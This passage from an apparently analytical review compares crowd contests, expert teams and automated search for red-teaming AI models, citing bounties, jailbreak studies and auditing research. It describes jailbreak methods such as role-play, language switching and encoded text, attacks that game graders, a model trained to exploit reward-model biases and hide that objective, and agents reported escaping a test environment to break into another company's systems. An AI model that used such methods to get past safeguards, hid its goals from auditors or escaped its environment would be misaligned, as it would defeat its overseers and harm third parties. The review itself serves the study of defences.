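The 1,075 participants, recruited online, tried to get harassing replies from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with weak safeguards. Each person had three chats with it. After every reply, participants saw a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how harassing the reply was. In the control group, the bonus for each chat depended on its most harassing reply.

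The other group also saw a novelty score, and their bonus depended on the harassment score multiplied by the novelty score. The novelty score measured how much a reply differed in meaning from the most similar reply anyone in the group had obtained in an earlier chat. If many people had already produced insults of one kind, another insult of that kind would earn little.

Multiplying by a number below 1 also cuts people's pay, which might make them try less hard, so Walter reports two versions of the experiment. In the first, novelty ranged from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could never earn more than the control group for an equally harassing reply. In the second, it ranged from 1 to 2, so they could never earn less. The table shows average scores on the original scale, using the reply with the highest product in each chat.

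| | Experiment 1, control | Experiment 1, novelty reward | Experiment 2, control | Experiment 2, novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

In both experiments, the product was about a fifth lower in the novelty group, even though only that group was trying to maximise it. The researchers had predicted that the reward would raise the product. If the reward had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time in the first experiment and 7% in the second, so the evidence that it lowered the product is only moderate. The evidence that harassment fell is stronger, and novelty hardly changed.

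Lower effort is an unlikely explanation. In the second experiment, the two groups sent almost the same number of messages per chat (9.5 and 9.7), yet the novelty group did worse. Walter thinks pursuing two goals at once distracted people, and notes that the same strategies produced less harassment in the novelty group.

Under the payment formula, typical novelty in the second experiment would have given a multiplier of about 1.35. Raising novelty by 0.1 would have increased the bonus by about 7%, whereas raising harassment from 0.2 to 0.4 would have doubled it. Someone who only wanted to maximise their pay should have concentrated on harassment, so the drop in harassment looks more like distraction than a deliberate trade-off.

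Walter also compared only the replies that passed a minimum harassment score. Among these, the novelty group's replies were significantly more novel in seven of eight comparisons. Walter recommends that organisers set a quality threshold before they pay for novelty, which is sensible, but neither experiment tested a reward with a threshold. The comparison may also overstate the novelty group's advantage. That group produced more replies with almost no harassment, so each of its harassing replies probably had fewer others like it and could score as more novel even if nobody explored more widely.

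A more basic problem is that the score mostly reflected a reply's topic. Replies produced by very different techniques got similar novelty scores. A tester could use the same role-play trick to get an insult about politics and then one about sport, and earn a novelty bonus for both. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if an organiser paid for new classes of failure.

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), an unfinished earlier draft about the same experiments, also reports that for a given amount of bonus money, the novelty group produced more novel harassment in the first experiment and less in the second. The first result is partly due to the bonus formula, which paid the novelty group less for the same reply.

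Differences between participants mattered more than the reward. The half who earned the most produced nearly all the novel harassment in both groups. Many people wrote hateful messages to the model, which happened in 37% to 48% of chats and worked fairly badly. Role-play and asking for more or nastier versions worked much better, and Walter suggests teaching testers such methods. But some of the difference may arise because people usually ask for a nastier version only after they have got a nasty reply.

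### What the instructions ask for

Instructions differ greatly between exercises. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated). Some exercises simply asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and split it into subcategories. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

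To measure the effect of such differences, Feffer and colleagues simulated red-teaming with language models as the attackers. They took the instructions from five real exercises for human testers and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making a particular poison.

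This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and a standard program refined each attack against each of five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Kind of harm | General target | Intermediate target | Specific target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
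| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, testers did better with very general or very specific targets than with intermediate ones, but only because of the results for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell as the targets became more detailed. The specific level also named just one harm of each kind, so the rise for psychological harm may be due more to the harm chosen than to the specific instructions.

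Asking for a severe harm by name can also trigger the tested model's safeguards. On GLM-5.2, which has strong safeguards, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the general target to about 5% with the other two.

Success rates were higher when instructions contained examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and lower when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). They were also higher with short or long instructions than with medium ones. These results are weaker evidence because the researchers didn't control which of the five original exercises included examples or definitions, and the exercises differed in many other ways.

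People may not respond as the attacking models did. For instance, Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may make an attacking model refuse, which is hardly a problem with human testers. They repeated the simulation with a much stronger model and found the same patterns, but they say that simulations can't replace studies with people.

The measured outcome was also attack success, not novelty. Attackers can imitate the examples they are given, so examples might raise the success rate while making the attacks more alike. An organiser who wants to find new classes of failure could be better off with instructions that produce fewer successes.

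Narrow instructions can limit human testers too. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One had written prompts to see if a government chatbot would repeat any of the 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms on a list. On a social media company's team, each member had a separate set of keywords, and they discussed nothing beyond those. More people on such a team would cover the list faster, but they would have little reason to look for a harm that isn't on it.

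Asking testers for original attacks can steer them away from old ones, which often still worked on new models in the contests. The tester with the long list recalled a manager who told the team to use their imagination, saying engineers would already have fixed anything documented online.

### DEF CON 2024 and the search for systematic flaws

Organisers can also change what testers have to prove. At DEF CON in 2023, testers looked for single prompts that produced bad answers from several models. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, testers in 2024 had to document flaws in one model. A flaw meant behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document that describes how a model and its safeguards should behave.

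The card included statistical claims, for example that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer doesn't contradict that claim, and two bad answers to 20 questions don't either, because a model that refuses exactly 95% would give at least two about 26% of the time. The same model would give at least 20 bad answers to 200 questions only about 0.3% of the time. On the second day, the organisers added a harder category that required hundreds of samples.

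Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission and described how in an article for CSET. He earned a first bounty with an ordinary jailbreak that got past the safeguards by switching between languages and formats. After talking to an organiser, he realised that the real target was the model card.

The card didn't say whether the model was suitable for legal advice. Shea-Blymyer asked it to summarise laws that did not exist, and it made up their contents. He submitted eight prompts that usually worked. The judges wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more about other invented documents.

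A contest that paid for every success might have counted these as 20 findings, but here they were evidence for a single finding, that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses. The flaw was deep in the sense of being general, but it wasn't rare. The model made things up readily, and Shea-Blymyer already knew language models do this. His contribution was to work out where made-up output would do harm.

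This is one winner's account, and nobody ran the same contest under the old rules for comparison. But the rules clearly changed what Shea-Blymyer did, since he started with a jailbreak and dropped it when he learned what the judges wanted.

When testers rely on statistical evidence, a larger crowd can produce more false findings. Suppose 1,000 testers each check the 95% promise on a different group of questions, and the model meets it for every group. At the usual 5% significance level, up to about 50 testers will appear to have found a flaw. Judges would need to repeat the tests on fresh questions or demand stronger evidence as the crowd grows.

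### Reviewing the reports

At DEF CON, a team of judges worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand. Manual review limits how much an organiser can gain from a larger crowd, because the number of testers can grow much faster than the number of people qualified to check their work.

If a contest receives 1,000 reports and each needs 30 minutes of review, reviewing them all takes 500 hours. If the reports contain five new failure classes, reviewers spend an average of 100 hours per class before anyone starts on a repair.

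The next class takes even more review time to find. If a crowd twice as large sends 2,000 reports and they contain six new classes, finding the sixth has taken another 500 hours of review. One reviewer who spends 30 hours a week on reports would need almost four months for the first thousand and just as long for the second.

If reviewers can recognise 600 of the first 1,000 reports as duplicates in five minutes each, the total review time falls from 500 hours to 250. But hurried reviewers make mistakes, and these affect rare failures most. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one valid report in five, a class of failure that appears in only one report has a 20% chance of being lost, while they will almost certainly notice one that appears in ten, since they would have to dismiss all ten reports to miss it.

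Reports can overwhelm reviewers, as they did at the curl project. Between 2019 and January 2026, its bug bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, somewhat more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted incorrect reports written by AI tools.

In February 2026, the Linux and open-source news site LWN reported on a talk in which curl's Daniel Stenberg listed what he had tried. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little, but curl eventually stopped paying for reports.

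The flood of reports soon returned. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg says that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. He adds that almost all the reporters now seemed to use AI and that most of the reports were very good.

If each report takes 30 minutes to read, reading time per confirmed vulnerability fell from more than ten hours to a little over three. Total reading time still doubled, and a plausible report probably takes longer to check than obvious nonsense.

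Ending the bounty can't explain all of this, because AI tools improved over the same months and curl changed its reporting platform twice. But the flood of reports returned, which shows that a project can receive a great many without paying for any. Reporters may want the credit or be testing their tools.

Most reports still didn't describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven reports in one week, one of which was confirmed. Many of the other reports curl receives describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. These are worth fixing, but someone looking only for security flaws would count them as wasted effort.

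Stenberg also noticed duplicate reports so detailed that he didn't think people could have written them unaided. Perhaps many reporters were running similar models on the same code. When he asked other maintainers informally, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trends.

By October, curl's maintainers could no longer keep up with the reports. They asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders could help assess them. Attackers can read those reports too, but the maintainers accepted that risk to reduce their workload.

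Reviewers who are paid per report will tend to rush, and a company that judges reports on its own product may prefer to reject them. Researchers at the German economics institute ZEW have proposed separating the organisers, the testers and the people who validate the results, with different goals and incentives for each. This might make the decisions more reliable, though it wouldn't make review cheaper.

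### Repairing a case or a class

After review, the developer can block the exact prompt in a report or try to remove the weakness behind it, and this choice affects what later testers find. Suppose the next 1,000 successful reports would come from five classes in the proportions below.

| Class | Reports if the developer blocks only known prompts | Reports if the developer removes classes A and B |
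|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 900 |
| D | 9 | 90 |
| E | 1 | 10 |

If attackers can easily reword the blocked prompts, the mix of reports stays almost the same, and reviewers have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one class E report in the next 1,000. If classes A and B are gone instead, reviewers will almost certainly see class E and will probably have about ten examples to learn from.

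Testers need ten times as many attempts to produce those 1,000 successes, because nine-tenths of the attempts that used to succeed no longer work. That is a good trade if an attempt takes far less effort than a review. A low success rate after a repair can also mean that each remaining success is more valuable.

In ordinary software, developers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws by changing the design. In September 2026, curl's maintainers learned of a serious flaw in which the program kept using memory after releasing it. They fixed that flaw, and they have also been replacing many of the direct memory references that allow such mistakes with identifiers that the program looks up each time, which is slightly slower but safer.

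Fixing a single case can attract more reports. Stenberg observed that when curl announces a fix, many researchers immediately use AI to search for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fix. Those reports may be useful, but maintainers could have avoided some by looking for related cases first.

AI developers often have no complete fix for a class of failure, as with prompt injection, and their organisations may resist the fixes that are possible. Most of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when changing the design would be expensive and could delay the release. One interviewee described an attack on an AI weather system that reached the sensors behind it. The defenders had no way to fix the weakness, and managers ordered the testers to stop. More testers would not have helped there, because the company already had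 a severe finding that it couldn't act on.

Duplicate reports also become more useful after a repair. The fiftieth report of a known class of failure adds almost nothing before the developer acts, but the next report after the developer claims to have removed the class shows that the repair failed. An organiser who wants to know whether repairs work should therefore resume paying for reports of a class once the developer says it is fixed.

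## What small expert teams find

Reviewers spend less time on reports from testers who can tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. A small expert team may have this knowledge and weeks to spend on one target. The developer may also let the team see things the public can't, such as the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data or the company's internal records.

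Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises and found that crowds usually had a time limit and concentrated on risks where attacks succeeded quickly. Some testers kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so risks that take more work may have gone untested. Expert teams had fewer limits on their time, chose different risks and explored them in more detail.

### Knowledge and time

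Suppose a model answers a forbidden question about a chemical weapon. Anyone can see that it didn't refuse, but it takes a chemist to judge whether the answer would work. Experts can therefore identify dangerous answers that look ordinary and rule out alarming ones that are wrong.

Wrong answers are common with some jailbreaks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two jailbreaks that split a request into pieces and disguise the model's reply. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. More capable models may lose less accuracy. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, cite later research in which the loss disappears as models improve.

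Experts don't always agree on how workable or harmful a request is. Timm and colleagues had two specialists rate each of 180 technical requests on both measures. The specialists in chemistry and explosives partly disagreed, perhaps because many of the same materials and procedures have legitimate uses.

Testers need the most time where safeguards are strongest. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute have broken every system they tried. They needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Visitors to DEF CON in 2023 had 50 minutes each. At the institute's pace, that was enough time to break the weaker safeguards several times, but not the biological ones.

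If attempts were independent, five people with an hour each would do as well as one person with five hours. But if each attempt builds on the last, the five will do worse, because each of them has to learn the system from the beginning.

### Searching broadly and deeply at US Cyber Command

People who look for software flaws often pick one program and stay with it. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues compared this "depth-first" strategy with a "breadth-first" one, in which people do the easy preparation on many programs and let fuzzers do the rest.

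The 12 participants came from US Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations in computer networks. Most had little experience. Of the 15 applicants, eight had been hacking for less than a year. The researchers divided the 12 into two teams of six with similar experience. After a day of training in November 2019, each team spent four working days on one strategy and then four on the other. One team started with depth and the other with breadth, so that practice would not favour either strategy.

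The targets came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for network routers. Teams using the depth-first strategy had two programs to attack, both of which accept network connections by default. With the breadth-first strategy, they could choose from about 1,000 others, and their leader encouraged them to drop any program they couldn't deal with in about two hours. Participants wrote harnesses, which pass a fuzzer's inputs to the program under test. The researchers later ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each, and counted the distinct bugs.

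| Team and strategy | Harnesses | Distinct bugs in each of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth second | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, breadth first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, depth second | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Both teams found about 11 times as many bugs with the broad strategy as with the deep strategy. Those bugs were also more varied and more relevant to security. With the broad strategy, each team found several flaws that make a program write outside its allotted memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take control. Neither team found any of these flaws with the deep strategy.

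Nosco and colleagues think the deep strategy wasted people's time. Beginners soon ran out of work they could do, and others spent days on one complicated component while ignoring the rest of the program. People also kept working on a target while a fuzzer was already making progress toward the answer.

The comparison is uneven, because 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two, and the two were harder than average. Nosco and colleagues accept this, but argue that it reflects real systems, where bugs exist in many places and a single hard target is seldom the easiest place to find them. That is a good argument if any bug in the system will do, but finding bugs in other programs doesn't help an organiser who needs to know whether one particular program is safe.

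The evidence is also weaker than the large difference suggests. The statistical test seems to treat the three runs of the same harnesses as separate observations, so it shows that luck in the fuzzing can't explain the gap, but there were only two teams. The teams' leaders were also investigators in the study, which set out to improve on the deep strategy. The table counts only what the fuzzers found, so it would miss a flaw that someone noticed by reading the code.

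Still, the result casts some doubt on the belief that finding deep failures requires long concentration on one target. In this experiment, people who moved on quickly found the most severe kind of bug. Its effect was deep, but it was presumably not hard to find once somebody ran a fuzzer on the right program.

Experts can also find bugs by concentrating on the same software for longer. Nosco and colleagues mention researchers at Google's Project Zero who found 26 bugs over a year in the libraries behind Apple's Safari browser, using tools they had built. Four days with mostly inexperienced people is not a fair test of that kind of work. Nosco and colleagues suggest that beginners search widely and write down where they got stuck, so that experts can concentrate on programs where beginners and fuzzers have failed.

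An AI team could do something similar by spending two hours on each language, tool and file type that a product supports before choosing where to spend a month. The experiment didn't test this, and the parts of an AI product may be less separate than the programs in OpenWrt.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic tested a defence called constitutional classifiers first with a selected group and then, in February 2025, with the public. The classifiers are models that check users' messages and the main model's replies, and block harmful content. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and forbid.

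Testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. Such a jailbreak is deep in the sense that it is general, and it is more dangerous than a single bad answer because somebody trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, a bounty that 800 people applied to join. Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. The invitees included professors and professional red-teamers but also newcomers, so they were a selected crowd rather than a small expert team. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the public demonstration, which was open to anyone.

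| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Active testers | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours of testing | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Recorded activity | 113 jailbreak reports | Over 300,000 chat interactions |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

The open crowd seems to have found what the selected one missed. But it did so in fewer hours, and much else had changed.

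The demonstration's defence was probably weaker than the bounty's. The bounty used a prototype so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The demonstration apparently used an updated version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reports that the two were similarly robust in automated tests, but people may have found the less strict version easier to get past.

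The demonstration also covered only chemical weapons, while the bounty's questions included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bounty participants could usually revise a report once, after learning which of their answers had passed. In the demonstration, an automatic grader judged answers immediately, which makes it much easier to improve an attack step by step.

The payments differed too. The bounty paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered. On the third day of the demonstration, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

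Chance could also explain the difference, even if the defence, the rules and the testers' skill had all been the same. If testers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a group that worked for 4,720 hours would still have about a 28% chance of finding none.

A team of two found the universal jailbreak, so this was a success for a small team as well as for an open contest. The contest meant Anthropic didn't have to know in advance which two people to choose.

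The bounty's participants also found a failure nobody had asked them to look for. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending text briefly after a classifier had flagged it. The best reports tended to exploit the grading, either by rewording dangerous questions as innocent ones or by getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

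### The successor system

Cunningham and colleagues tested four later systems, including a new implementation of the 2025 design. They recorded a high-risk flaw when one attack drew answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack counted as universal only if it drew answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
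|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also uses the main model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours finding each of the four universal jailbreaks against the 2025 design. The one universal jailbreak against the next system took 100 hours to find. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find.

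That is the lowest rate of the four, about 0.005 flaws per thousand attempts, but it is based on only one flaw. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance would be nearly 50%. The production version is probably better than the 2025 design, but these figures can't show that it is harder to break than the two-stage system. Anthropic also replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

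In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system. Bounty participants had made 569,000 attempts on the same system without finding one, so this is better evidence for expert teams than the comparison between the first bounty and the demonstration.

However, the experts needed "substantial effort and automated tools", and the footnote doesn't give the number of experts or the hours they worked. Their success could be due to skill, time, better tools or a combination. Bounty participants with the same tools might have done as well.

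### One expert against random search

Timm and colleagues at the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI kept the tools the same and changed only who chose the attacks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, encoded text and fabricated earlier conversation. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

They tried the attacks on four developers' leading models in June and July 2026. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

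| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, out of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. They were also more likely to work in several fields, so the expert found deeper failures in the sense that they were more general.

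But the expert did best on the same combinations of model and field as the random search, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made sharper attacks on the same weak points and didn't uncover a different kind of weakness. Most of the 385 successes on Grok recombine a small set of effective techniques, so they represent far fewer than 385 different failures.

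The design gave the expert little chance to do anything else. The expert had to use the same building blocks, divide the attacks almost evenly among 23 core strategies, and choose them all without adapting to a model's replies. An expert without these limits might have found something new, as the ones who broke Anthropic's two-stage system perhaps did. With fixed attacks, the expert did no better than random search against the two strongest models.

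The dollar figures cover only the random search, so they don't show whether hiring an expert is worthwhile. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, as FAR.AI explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For the two strongest models, $14,000 is an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search, if one exists among the attacks being searched. The figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

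### A hidden objective

Some failures may not be recognisable from a model's answers. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise in which they gave a model a hidden objective and trained it not to reveal that objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

The model's objective was to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. For instance, if a reward model scored answers with long lists too highly, a model with this objective would write long lists whether or not they helped the user.

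Three of the four teams discovered the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes their success largely to having samples of the training data, which the fourth team lacked. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary customer would.

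One failed team doesn't show that outsiders can't work out the objective. If each outside team had a 1% chance, 300 teams would have a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance were zero, more teams wouldn't help, and the exercise is consistent with either case.

Outsiders could notice that the model had odd habits. They would find it much harder to see that the habits had a common cause, because they would have to connect each one to a bias in a program they had never seen. One of 300 teams might still guess correctly, but the teams would probably also produce hundreds of wrong theories, and without the training data they couldn't reliably tell which was right. A crowd might therefore find the explanation without access to that data, but someone with access would still have to confirm it.

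*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to be more optimistic about outsiders. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that an automated investigator did best with tools that needed only the models' answers. The most effective tools generated varied prompts, and a varied crowd could do that too. But finding a strange behaviour may be easier than finding the objective behind it, and people might make better use of internal access than the automated investigator did.

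Goyal and colleagues measured how far more queries can make up for less access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal activity each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The answer depended on the task:

- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, the number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access.
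- To detect whether a developer had secretly replaced a model's real response with its response to another input, access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, seeing one layer of internal activity was crucial. Further layers added little, and more queries or a larger auditor helped modestly.

The models in the first two tasks were small classifiers, and better auditing methods might need less access. More queries are also not the same as more people with different ideas. Even so, the results suggest that outsiders testing through a chat window, however many there are, can discover a fact about a model only if evidence of it shows up in the model's outputs.

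Internal records can be just as important after an incident. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. A crowd with ordinary access to OpenAI's products could hardly have reconstructed what happened.

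The three researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A company that gives a small team access usually also decides what the team may see, so even a skilled team can miss a failure because of its terms of access.

### The tester who isn't selected

The best argument for a crowd is that experts may share habits. Both Cyber Command teams found no bugs in one of their two deep targets and three or four in the other. They had taken the same fuzzing class and had the same tools, so a third team like them would probably have found nothing in the first target either.

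Selecting testers can also exclude the only person who knows a particular method. Anthropic turned away 395 of the 800 people who applied for its bounty. If one applicant had a method that nobody else knew, and it was unrelated to the selection criteria, that person had a 49% chance of being rejected. Selecting for experience could raise that chance, because unusual methods may come from people with unusual backgrounds, such as the Melbourne lawyer who did best in Gray Swan's first contest.

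FAR.AI's results give some support to experts' judgement. The red-teamer left out techniques that seemed unlikely to work, and in the random attacks several of these, on average, had little effect or made attacks worse. But a technique that usually fails might still be the one that beats a particular defence, and only the random search would have included it.

An organiser can also recruit experts from many places. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, announced that Microsoft was forming an External Red Team Alliance to do this. Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack. Microsoft argues that no internal team has all the knowledge needed to find the most serious failures.

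The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026). If every lab received the same amount, the total would be $450,000, three times what Anthropic paid in its bounty and demonstration combined. The labs can spend the money on whatever research they like, which should keep their approaches varied, but Microsoft can't count on them to test a particular product. The announcement contains no findings, so it is too early to say whether this kind of group finds more than a single team.

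To measure what they miss by being selective, organisers could admit a random tenth of the applicants they would otherwise reject. In Anthropic's case, that would have meant about 40 more testers. If these extra testers found classes of failure that the selected testers had missed, the selection was too strict. If they found nothing new, it might still have been too strict, because each rejected applicant would have had only a 10% chance of being admitted.

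## How automated search scales and where it repeats itself

A program can make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for a few dozen, and a developer can run many copies of it at once. Researchers can also restart a program from the same point, which they can't do with a person who already knows the answer. They can therefore test what extra attempts and extra searchers find more cleanly with automated search than with contests.

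### The loop behind automated attacks

Most automated attacks repeat four steps, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Attacker Moves Second* as propose, score, select and update. The program writes candidate attacks, tries them on the target and scores the results. It then keeps the most promising candidates and uses them to write the next batch. Human testers work in much the same way.

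The main families of method differ in what they do with earlier attempts:

| Method | How it uses earlier attempts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | It ignores them and makes another random variation of the same request | The target's replies |
| Evolutionary search | It keeps the best ones and alters or combines them, often with a language model | The replies and a score |
| Reinforcement learning | It adjusts the attacking model to write more attacks like those that scored well | The replies, a score and an attacking model it can train |
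| Gradient methods | It calculates which small changes to the text should push the target towards a chosen reply | Usually the target's weights |

Gradient methods worked very well against image classifiers but have been much less reliable against language models, because text can't be changed gradually and changing one word can alter the whole reply. They can also be slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise about 20 word fragments.

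Their own evolutionary search used far fewer, at most 800 per scenario. One language model rewrote earlier attacks, and another graded each result from 1 to 10. The grades distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. If the program received only success or failure, it could only search at random.

But a program will also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an attacking model had to make the target print a certain phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. This revealed very little about the defence being tested. *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes a target instructed never to output symbols or pictograms. The attacking model asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A developer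 who doesn't read the successful attacks may therefore mistake grading errors for failures of the model.

### How success grows with attempts

Repeated sampling is the easiest method to study because only the number of attempts changes. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues made random, superficial changes to harmful requests and tried up to 10,000 versions of each. At least one version worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

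They found that success followed a power law. If S(N) is the share of requests that have produced a harmful answer after N attempts each, then approximately

−ln S(N) = aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. As N grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and S(N) approaches 100%.

The table compares two cases in which ten attempts per request break 10% of the requests. In the first, b is 0.3, and in the second, every request is equally hard.

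| Attempts per request | Requests broken, power law | Requests broken, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 32% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 56% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 75% | Almost 100% |

The power law rises much more slowly, which suggests that some requests are far harder to break than others, as in the system with six failures of unequal odds.

In the power-law column, the share of broken requests rises from 10% to 75%, but the program uses only one technique. If a filter that undid the random changes would stop all these attacks, they belong to a single failure class. The power law describes how reliably one method works as attempts increase, and it would look the same no matter how many other weaknesses the model had.

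A program that learns from its attempts can also succeed more often without finding more classes of failure. A program that breaks a given task 90% of the time after 500 attempts, up from 10% after five, has become better at finding a way to break it. It usually stops once it succeeds, so a second, quite different way of breaking the same task would not appear in the results.

Learning from earlier attempts makes the search more efficient. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it was given earlier results and could revise its attack than when it made independent attempts. This advantage tended to grow with the number of queries. However, Nasr and colleagues found that their evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Because results varied a lot from run to run, they suspect that several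 separate searches would make better use of extra queries than one longer search.

A more capable attacker can achieve more than a weaker one making extra attempts. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, and GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 trained extensively to attack other models, the same ten tasks, which involved making a coding agent leak data. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. Each model had only three runs. Still, a developer who had seen only GPT-5.5's results might have concluded that the search had found nearly everything.

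Success depends just as much on the target model. GPT-Red's success rate in one set of prompt injection scenarios fell with each successive OpenAI model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. But part of that drop came from OpenAI training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do better.

### Four types of failure from 20 agents or 100

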